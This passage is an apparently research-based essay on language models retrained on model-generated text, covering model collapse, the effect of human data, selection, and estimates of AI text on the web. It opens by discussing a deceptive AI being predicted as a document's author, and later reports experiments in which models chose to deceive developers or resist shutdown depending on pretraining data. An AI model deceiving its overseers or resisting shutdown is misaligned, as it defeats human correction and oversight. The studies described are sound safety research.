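The probability of about 91% that the deceptive AI is the author assumes that it would certainly produce that particular document. If it would do so only one time in a hundred, the probability falls to about 9%. Hubinger and colleagues defend the high figure by supposing that the AI knows which prompts people will use and arranges the world to match them. They accept that the danger is smaller if the AI wouldn't reliably arrange the world this way. A predictor that expects most capable AI systems to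 be helpful would also mostly imitate helpful ones.

Hubinger and colleagues offer only weak direct evidence. They had GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI and then complete the sentence "This article was written by", which it completed with "an AI writer". But the model had already been trained to follow instructions, and that training may have taught it to describe itself as an AI. When they put the same sentence at the start of the article, the model completed it with "Sophia". Later attempts to repeat the original result produced different text.

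When the models Bai and colleagues tested named GPT or Claude as a text's author, they often cited the text's quality as a reason. Language models do, then, sometimes treat quality as a clue to authorship. However, the models were answering a direct question about authorship, and every candidate on their list was an AI, so the experiment doesn't show that a model continuing a document would switch to imitating an AI because the document was good.

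The argument applies best to a model trained only on a corpus, which must infer from the prompt alone whose writing to imitate. Further training gives a chatbot a default author, the assistant, and G. and Lindsey found that its predictions are most confident in that role. A chatbot asked for a difficult proof will probably give the assistant's best attempt. It still matters whether the assistant itself is trustworthy, and that depends on the further training as well as on log-loss.

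Hubinger and colleagues suggest several ways to lower the probability a model gives to an AI having written the text it predicts. Developers could remove AI-written text from the corpus, but some would probably get through, and a manipulative AI could persuade people to publish its ideas under their own names. Users could describe a world in which a disaster had stopped AI development, but an improbable disaster would be evidence of deception. The simplest suggestion is to ask for no more than the model can do, because a more ambitious request makes an AI author more likely without improving the answer.

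Feeding answers back into the prompt makes the problem worse. If users ask for a year of research, paste the result into a new prompt and ask for another year's work, the second prompt will show a year of research that appeared overnight. People are less likely to have written that than the same research spread over a year, and each further round makes a human author less likely.

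## What happens to a model retrained on its own outputs?

A model trained on its own samples stays the same on average, because the expected gradient is zero. In practice, a model's outputs are usually used to train its successor. People publish text that the model wrote, and the text enters the next model's training corpus. Developers fit the next model to that corpus by log-loss, as if people had written everything in it. That model then writes text that is used to train a third.

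If the second model were trained on unlimited text from the first and fit it perfectly, it would have the same probabilities as the first, and so would every later model trained this way. But real corpora are finite, so each contains slightly too much of some things and too little of others, and may miss a rare item altogether.

### Two words and 100 samples

Suppose people write only two words, "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. Developers fit the first model to 100 words of human text, and each later model to 100 words written by its predecessor. If a model's probability of writing "yes" is p, the next model's probability p′ is the share of "yes" among the 100 words. On average p′ equals p, but its variance is p(1 − p)/100. The average of p′(1 − p′) is therefore

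p − p² − p(1 − p)/100 = 0.99 × p(1 − p).

The chance that two words drawn at random differ is 2p(1 − p), so p(1 − p) measures variety. It shrinks by an average of 1% per generation, to 90% of its original value after ten generations and about 37% after 100. This process, called sampling drift, has no preferred direction. After five generations, p is typically about ten percentage points above or below 70%.

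The process ends when one word disappears. If "no" is missing from a corpus, the next model gives it a probability of zero and never writes it again. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show that such a process always ends with a single item, and that each item's chance of being the one left equals its original probability. Here "yes" is the word left in 70% of runs. A word that began at 1% would eventually disappear in 99% of runs.

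A larger corpus slows the drift. With a million words per generation, p(1 − p) falls by only about 0.01% in 100 generations. But a word with a frequency of one in a million still has a 37% chance of being absent from the next corpus. More text would make losing that word less likely, but rarer items could still disappear, and a language has many rare names, facts and turns of phrase.

Neural networks copy frequencies only approximately. They give some probability to words and phrases they have never seen, so a lost item can come back, along with strings no person would write. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish these errors from sampling error. A network may be unable to represent the true distribution, or training may not find the best fit. Either error can also accumulate over generations, and unlike sampling drift, it can shift every run in the same direction.

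### Adding human text

Now suppose that a share h of every new corpus is fresh human text. If the current model writes "yes" with probability p, the expected share of "yes" in the next corpus is

f(p) = 0.7h + (1 − h)p.

This is a linear response function with an influence slope of 1 − h. Without human text, nothing corrects a model's chance errors. With any amount of human text, the only fixed point is 70%, and the average distance from it is multiplied by 1 − h each generation.

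Chance still moves p around that value. With n words per corpus, its long-run variance is

(0.7 × 0.3/n) / [1 − (1 − h)²(1 − 1/n)].

For 100 words, this gives:

| Human share of each corpus | Typical distance from 70% | Average p(1 − p), relative to human text |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46 points | 0% |
| 1% | 27 points | 66% |
| 10% | 10 points | 95% |
| 50% | 5.3 points | 98.7% |
| 100% | 4.6 points | 99% |

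A corpus that is half human-written is almost as good as an entirely human-written one. Human text also restores words the model has stopped producing. If people wrote 10% of each corpus, a word that they use 1% of the time would reappear in about one corpus in ten.

In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) split a retrained model's error into sampling error from the latest round and error inherited from earlier rounds. They find that confidence intervals that count only the latest round's error can be much too narrow. In the table, the typical error at a 10% human share is 10 points, but a statistician who looked at a single corpus would expect about 4.6.

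### The 2024 experiment on model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues, whose paper in *Nature* popularized the term "model collapse", define it as a process in which each generation of models pollutes the next generation's training data with its output. Models lose rare content in early collapse. By late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

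They tested this with OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. Training it further on Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity (e raised to the average log-loss per token) from 115 to 34, so the log-loss fell from 4.74 to 3.53. They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens in the training set and had it write the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations.

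When language models were retrained on earlier models' outputs and none of the original text, later generations predicted real Wikipedia articles less well. They could still do part of the task, but their writing deteriorated. By the ninth generation, a model given a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the decline was minor.

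More of the generated text consisted of passages to which the first model assigned high probability, which fits the loss of rare content. But the text also contained a growing number of passages that the first model would almost never have produced. Repetition alone didn't explain the decline, since penalising repeated phrases doubled the perplexity.

This experiment doesn't isolate sampling drift. Shumailov and colleagues generated text by beam search, which tracks several likely continuations and outputs the most probable one it finds. Like sampling at a low temperature, this favours common text at every step. Some of the loss of variety therefore probably came from beam search and would have occurred even with an unlimited corpus.

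### Replacing old text or adding to it

In the experiment without original data, each new dataset replaced the previous one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the earlier text and adding the new text to it. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each generation then wrote as much text as the original collection contained. The log-loss per token on held-out original stories was:

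| Model | First generation | Fourth, adding text | Fourth, replacing text | Tenth, replacing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

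Replacing the original text with synthetic text raised the loss for every model, and low-temperature sampling raised it much more. Adding synthetic text to the original lowered the loss slightly, probably in part because models trained longer, each making one pass through a corpus that kept growing. But longer training can't explain the whole difference between replacing and adding. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a purely synthetic corpus of the same growing size, the 9-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.18 in the fourth generation, compared with 1.74 when they kept the original text.

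They explain the result with a simpler case, linear regression, in which each model fits a line or plane to data produced by its predecessor. If c is the error of the first model, the error after n generations is

- c × n if new data replace the old
- c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if new data are added.

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The nth generation's data make up only 1/n of the corpus accumulated by then, so their sampling error adds 1/n² as much to the squared error.

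The two-word model behaves almost the same way. If developers keep every word and add 100 more each generation, the average value of p(1 − p) never falls below 98.4% of its original value, however many generations follow. After 100 generations only 1% of the corpus is human, but the drift stays bounded because each new batch of text has less influence than the last. Early errors stay in the corpus, though, and only fresh human text can correct them.

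A model's average loss can stay stable while rare content disappears from its outputs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of celebrities. Even when they kept all the earlier images, the error rose slowly, and fewer of the generated faces had details such as glasses. They also mention an earlier study by others in which image models deteriorated even though data accumulated, apparently when each generation added twice as much synthetic data as had accumulated so far.

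The "real" data in the language experiment were synthetic too, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories. The experiment tests whether small models keep the patterns of a simple original corpus. It gives much weaker evidence about whether large models would keep the rare facts in human writing.

### How much real data is enough?

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied a case between pure replacement and accumulation. Every generation trains on the same fixed set of real data plus λ synthetic items for each real one, all from the latest model. They proved that retraining returns to the best available model if it starts close enough to it and

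λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

ε is the distance between the real data and the best model of the chosen kind, L bounds how much the curvature of the log-loss varies between data points, and α is the smallest curvature of the average log-loss at that best model. When ε is close to zero, meaning the best model is nearly perfect, the condition allows just under one synthetic item for every two real ones. With finite data, the models stay near the best one but don't reach it exactly.

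The condition guarantees stability, but retraining can be stable without it. The two-word model, for example, has a stable average with any human share above zero. In experiments by Bertrand and colleagues with diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, retraining on small photographs of objects and animals was stable even with equal amounts of real and synthetic data. Retraining on faces was stable only with less than one synthetic image for every two real ones. Retraining on synthetic images alone failed in both cases. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, a 2024 paper, later improved the stability result for mixed data.

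Bertrand and colleagues relate their work to performative prediction, since a model's output changes the data that its successor learns from. Their result also shows that training can stay stable without new human data, because every generation can reuse the original set. But a model can't learn about later events from an old corpus.

### What counts as model collapse?

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Under three of them, a model collapses if its loss on real data rises at all, rises by a large amount or rises without limit. Under four others, it collapses if its output becomes less varied, loses or blurs categories, loses rare content or starts to include invented content. Under the last, it collapses if extra data improve it less than they would if all the data were real.

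Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In one experiment with generated faces, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

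Schaeffer and colleagues found similar ambiguity in a 2023 version of the OPT-125m experiment. Perplexity on real text rose at first, then fell back and settled at 12.5 to 50% above its original level, an extra log-loss of about 0.12 to 0.41 per token.

They argue that the most alarming predictions depend on developers throwing away all their old data after each generation, which developers are unlikely to do. Meta, for example, trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. But they take the loss of rare content seriously and think attention to total collapse has distracted researchers from it.

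*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, a 2025 paper, argues for judging single runs instead of averages, because a developer can afford to train only one series of large models. In the two-word model without human text, the average of p over many runs stays at 70%, but every run eventually produces only one of the two words.

Whether a small amount of synthetic text causes collapse also depends on the definition of collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion can cause it. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which a model can stop improving as its dataset grows, even if only 0.1% of the data is synthetic. This result is compatible with the experiments with accumulating data, since a model can stop improving without getting worse.

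The limit on improvement may also be too small to matter. Suppose 0.1% of a large corpus comes from a source that writes "yes" 84% of the time, and the rest comes from people, who write "yes" 70% of the time. The corpus frequency is then 70.014%, and adding more data with the same mix won't bring it to 70%. But this raises log-loss on human text by only about 0.00000005. A larger share or a stronger bias could have a serious effect, so the size of the error matters more than whether it disappears.

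### Do larger models collapse more easily?

The language models in these two experiments had at most 126 million parameters. Among the models Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested, size made no clear difference. After four generations of replacement, the loss had risen by 0.58, 0.66, 0.62 and 0.53, in order from the smallest model to the largest.

That range is too narrow to predict what would happen to a model a thousand times larger. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse. According to *Context Collapse*, theory predicts this for models still too small to fit their training data exactly, because a larger model can learn subtler flaws in synthetic data. Shumailov and colleagues had already noted that greater capacity could reduce errors or compound them.

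*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a more recent theoretical paper, studies networks of models that learn from one another. Collapse occurs when the models' sources keep drifting, but a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its source is stable. For example, if every new version of a small model learns from one fixed larger model, its errors don't accumulate from version to version. A stable source is a better reason than size to expect a model to avoid collapse.

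The number of sources may also matter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Schaffelder and Gatt in which training on text from a few synthetic sources made models more fragile than training on text from many. It also describes continued use of human data as the standard remedy. It is uncertain how much replacing the training data with model outputs over several generations would damage a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and small experiments can't settle the question.

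### How much text on the web is synthetic?

The best available estimates of how much web text is AI-generated are based on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training data. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

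The share varied widely between different parts of the web:

| Pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Least-linked sites | 27.5% |
| Most-linked sites | 11.6% |

These figures depend on software that detects AI text, which sometimes flags human writing and sometimes misses AI writing. Visokay and colleagues used two detectors: Open Pangram, which was trained on labelled examples, and Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. To measure false alarms, they ran both on web snapshots from before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. In tests on labelled text, it caught about 72.5% of English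 passages written entirely by AI, but 36.3% of non-English ones.

In its simplest form, the correction for these errors is

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If the detector flags 27% of English pages, the true share is (0.27 − 0.045)/(0.725 − 0.045), or about 33%. Visokay and colleagues used a more detailed statistical model that also accounts for page length, type of site and uncertainty in the error rates. The non-English estimate is weaker because more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of their test sets included.

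Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reached a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, finding signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. They also used Open Pangram, but didn't correct for its errors. Pew reports that the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release, so it was probably set more strictly than in the other study.

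A stricter setting misses more AI text, but this may not explain the whole gap. If the detector still caught 72.5% of AI pages at that setting, the corrected share would be about 13%. For the corrected share to match the estimate of 32.8%, the detector would have to catch only 28% of them. The studies also selected pages and extracted their text differently, so the true share for English pages remains quite uncertain.

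The share is higher among new pages, because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10 to 15% of pages gave a date. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the firm Graphite analyzed 55,400 English articles and lists. Graphite found that AI had written most of the text in about half of the new articles since early 2025, and that this share had stopped growing. It reports false-alarm rates of 1.4 to 1.8% for the three detectors it used.

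Detectors are less reliable for judging individual texts. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a test of seven older detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. A developer who removed every flagged page could therefore remove some kinds of human writing along with the AI text.

Developers choose and weight their sources, so the share of AI pages in a training corpus can differ from the share on the web. But if a corpus had the web's estimated 24%, sampling drift would be a minor problem. In the two-word model, p would typically be 4.7 percentage points from 70%, compared with 4.6 for purely human text. Synthetic text could still change later models if it differed consistently from human writing.

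### Does the loop reward a model for shaping its successors?

The loop creates a path from one model to the next:

first model's parameters → its text → second corpus → second model's loss.

But no path leads back to the first model's loss, because developers computed that loss on a corpus that already existed. By the earlier test, no model in the series has a control incentive on its successor's corpus, and training does not reward any model for making that corpus easier to predict.

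The training loss can still fall from one generation to the next. In the two-word model without human text, the entropy of the output falls by an average of about 0.005 per generation while both words remain common. If the probability of "yes" has drifted from 70% to 80%, the model's text has an entropy of 0.500, compared with 0.611 for human text. The next model will therefore probably have a lower training loss, even though a model that gives "yes" 80% has a higher loss on human text (0.639). Someone who saw only the training losses might conclude that the models were learning to make their own task easier.

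Rewarding a model for its influence would have a very different effect from ordinary retraining. Suppose developers scored a model on the next corpus, which was 10% human writing and 90% the model's own, and gave it credit for its effect on that corpus. The prediction with the lowest expected loss would be about 99.4% "yes", with a loss of 0.187 compared with 0.611 for an honest 70%. Under ordinary retraining with the same mix, the model's probability of "yes" stays around 70%, and from there it is as likely to move down as up at the next step.

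Sampling drift and a reward for influence can be hard to tell apart from one series of models. In 70% of runs without human text, sampling drift alone produces a model that writes only "yes". To detect a reward for influence, researchers would have to run the loop many times from the same starting point and check whether the average across runs moved.

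## How do selection and other models' text steer repeated retraining?

Sampling drift has no preferred direction, but selection also changes what the next model learns from. People publish the best of several drafts and upvote the posts they like, and developers then filter pages for quality.

Suppose text x survives with weight w(x), so that a text with weight 2 reaches the corpus twice as often as one with weight 1. The corpus then contains each text in proportion to its probability times its weight, and a model that minimises log-loss reproduces those proportions:

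p′(x)/p′(y) = [w(x)/w(y)] × p(x)/p(y).

Each refit therefore multiplies the odds by the ratio of the weights. If two phrases start out equally common and people keep one of them twice as often, its odds rise to 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32 to 1. After five generations the model uses the favoured phrase 97% of the time. A larger corpus slows sampling drift but not selection. A weak preference takes much longer to have an effect, and a phrase that people keep 1% more often needs about 70 generations to double its odds.

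Fresh human text limits the effect. Suppose a share h of every corpus is unfiltered human writing that uses the two phrases equally often. If the model uses the favoured phrase with probability p, its expected share of the next corpus is

f(p) = 0.5h + (1 − h) × 2p/(1 + p).

| Human share of each corpus | Favoured phrase after five generations | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 99.0% |
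| 10% | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 63.9% | 64.0% |

With drift alone, any amount of human text kept the average at the human frequency. With selection, human text only stops the favoured phrase from taking over completely. Even when half the corpus is human, the model's frequency for that phrase ends up 14 points above the human one.

### Curated self-training

The image generator Midjourney shows users four pictures for each prompt, and they choose one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains only the enlarged pictures. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Damien Ferbach and colleagues analyse what happens when developers retrain on choices like these. They assume that people see K candidates and pick each candidate x with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where the reward r(x) measures how much they like it.

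With very many candidates, e^r(x) is the weight w(x) above. Selection is weaker with few candidates, so for the two phrases, choosing from four multiplies the odds by about 1.7 in the first round instead of 2.

After t rounds with many candidates, each output's probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(t·r(x)), where r(x) is the output's reward. Ferbach and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning would reach the same distribution if it maximised the average reward minus 1/t times the divergence from the original model. So repeated log-loss training can have the same result as training that maximises reward, even though no training run computes the reward. If developers add no real data, the model converges to the best-liked outputs among those the first model could produce.

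Real data keeps the model closer to where it started. Suppose each corpus has λ selected outputs for every real item. One round of selection can multiply an output's probability by at most K, so if λ is below 1/(K − 1), no output ever becomes more than

1/[1 − λ(K − 1)]

times as common as in the real data. For four candidates and one selected picture per four real ones, the limit is four times.

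The experiments used small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, and a simulated user kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes over ten rounds. Another test rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward was not tied to a particular class, but the classes' shares of the output still became increasingly unequal because some classes are easier to recognise than others. When the training data contained one selected image for every two real ones, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

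The second test is more relevant to log-loss, because developers who kept only the web pages that an existing model predicted well would similarly be selecting for predictability. Some topics would probably suffer more than others. But that test used images, and a program selected them. Real users disagree with each other, and some may be hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image model from malicious selection. People's tastes can also change in response to what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a loop in which outputs shape the preferences that later determine which outputs are kept.

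### Models trained on one another's text

The web contains text from many developers' models. Suppose two developers have private human text in which "yes" makes up 80% and 60% of the words. Each new corpus has a share h of the developer's private text, and the rest is an equal mix of both models' output. After one refit, the gap between the models falls from 20 points to 20h points, which is 2 points if h is 10%. Both models have improved if they serve people who say "yes" 70% of the time, but each fits its own users less well if those users differ as the private texts do.

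Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, found that small language models trained on each other's output learned from private data they never saw, but also became alike. They gave three copies of a 350-million-parameter model different private datasets, two of science questions and one of school mathematics, and retrained them for 15 generations. Without shared output, one model had a loss of about 3 on a task where another had a loss of about 2. When half of the training data came from the models' pooled output, the first model's loss on that task also fell to about 2. The generated text started from prompts in the private datasets, so it was closer to the test tasks than ordinary web text would be.

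Vu and colleagues also analysed linear regression, where retraining settles down under fairly general conditions if every update reuses some original data.

Having several models can also slow collapse. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Damian Hodel and Jevin West divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. They then pooled the models' output, shuffled it and divided it up again for each of ten rounds. A single model had the lowest average perplexity over the first two or three rounds, but four models did best over all ten. The best number of models rose to 16 when they used a larger model, and barely changed when they replaced 10% of the generated text with real text.

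Variety may not fully explain this. Each of the 16 models trained on a sixteenth of the text, so each also trained on a smaller amount of bad data per round. Hodel and West think both effects matter. They also generated text by beam search, which may have made the single model deteriorate unusually fast.

The effect of selection is harder to predict when different groups of users select the outputs. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, prove that two models training on each other's selected output converge to a single stable pair if the share of real data is high enough. They also tested two image generators, one for users who like warm colours and one for users who like cool colours. Half of each training set was real. In each round, they gave the warm model 2,000 extra selected images in addition to the usual total of 8,000. This made its pictures warmer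 as long as no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. Above 30%, the extra selection made the warm model's pictures less satisfactory to its own users, because it added more images that reflected the other group's taste.

Conflicting tastes can also preserve variety. Suppose two models share one pool of text. Half of the pool passes through people who keep phrase A twice as often as phrase B, and the other half passes through people who do the opposite. Using A 50% of the time is then a stable fixed point of retraining. A model that uses A 60% of the time moves to 58.9% in the next generation, and neither phrase disappears.

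### Traits that filters may miss

People select texts by what they can see in them, but a model trained on those texts may also pick up traits that people can't see. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a "teacher" model, prompted to be obsessed with cats, wrote only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found a similar effect in ordinary prose. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase other people's text. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it.

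A developer couldn't remove such a bias by deleting pages that mention the animal. But the effect probably doesn't pass easily between different companies' models. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that it is particularly strong when teacher and student started as the same model. The title of the "LoRA artifact" paper attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) that adjusts only a small add-on to the network. If that is right, pre-training on web text may not transmit biases this way, because it adjusts the whole network.

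### Text about how AI behaves

Language models also learn from text about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on deceptive models. When a developer prompts a model to write as an AI assistant, the model predicts what an AI assistant would do, based partly on this text. A description of AI could therefore come true because a model trained on it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One version got ordinary web text. Another got web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which replaced about 9% of the documents. The other two got ordinary text plus synthetic articles, stories and papers about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The AI systems behaved well in one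 version's synthetic texts and badly in the other's.

Each model then answered questions as an AI assistant, choosing between a good action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or resisting shutdown. For 2,671 of the questions, the synthetic documents described similar situations, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents.

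| Text about AI in the corpus | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Natural amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while the effect of the bad examples was small and did not carry over. The filtering result is the best evidence that existing web text makes models behave worse, although a model trained on little text about AI may just fail to recognize why the misaligned option is attractive.

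Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training on example conversations and human-style preferences. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary text. The model with bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, perhaps because further training can correct a behaviour more easily when the model already represents it clearly. But some versions that got the bad examples only late in pre-training stayed worse.

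These questions had two options each, and a model could do well just by learning that AI assistants in stories pick the nicer one. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once and didn't use reinforcement learning, which most commercial chatbots go through.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that such effects can be fragile. They continued pre-training GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about fictional AI clerks who assign crews to trading voyages according to a fairness charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. When fairness and price conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples favoured the cheap crew over the fair one, it followed the charter only 13%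 of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

The charter text also helped less with rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. A model that had read about the charter followed those rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for one that had not. In a test with a different model, the charter text raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in a simple invented setting, and describe mixed results in other work. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found effects that lasted through reinforcement learning, while Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effects tended to disappear when models trained to reason.

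Text about AI therefore seems to set a model's default behaviour, which later training can strengthen or quickly override. A full loop would also require the model's behaviour to change what people write about AI, and neither experiment included that step. The influence slope from one generation's descriptions to the next is unknown.

### Selection without a reward

In these loops, a habit can spread without anyone rewarding a model for influencing its successors. Suppose people and a chatbot both end half of their answers with an invitation to share them, and readers repost those answers twice as often. After five refits on reposted answers, 97% of the chatbot's answers end with the invitation. As in retraining without selection, no model's training loss depended on the next corpus, even though the result looks like a strategy for spreading. Biologists likewise explain the spread of a gene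 without supposing that the gene aims at anything.

Developers would supply the missing reward for self-fulfilling outputs if they chose between models by their loss on a corpus those models had shaped. Say a company tests the fifth chatbot and a model fitted to human writing on recent answers, 97% of which contain the invitation. The chatbot's log-loss on whether the invitation appears is 0.136 and the other model's is 0.693, so the company keeps the chatbot. On human writing, the chatbot's loss would be 1.764 and the other model's would still be 0.693.

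The loop now includes the path

model's parameters → its text → readers' selection → corpus → loss → the model that developers keep.

The company's choice therefore favours models whose text spreads. If the company tests each model on text from that model's own users, its choice also favours models that have made their users' text more predictable, as with the forecasters in different cities.

A company can avoid this by comparing models on human writing that predates the models' release. This test can't measure what the models know about later events, so the company would also need recent text that people demonstrably wrote themselves.
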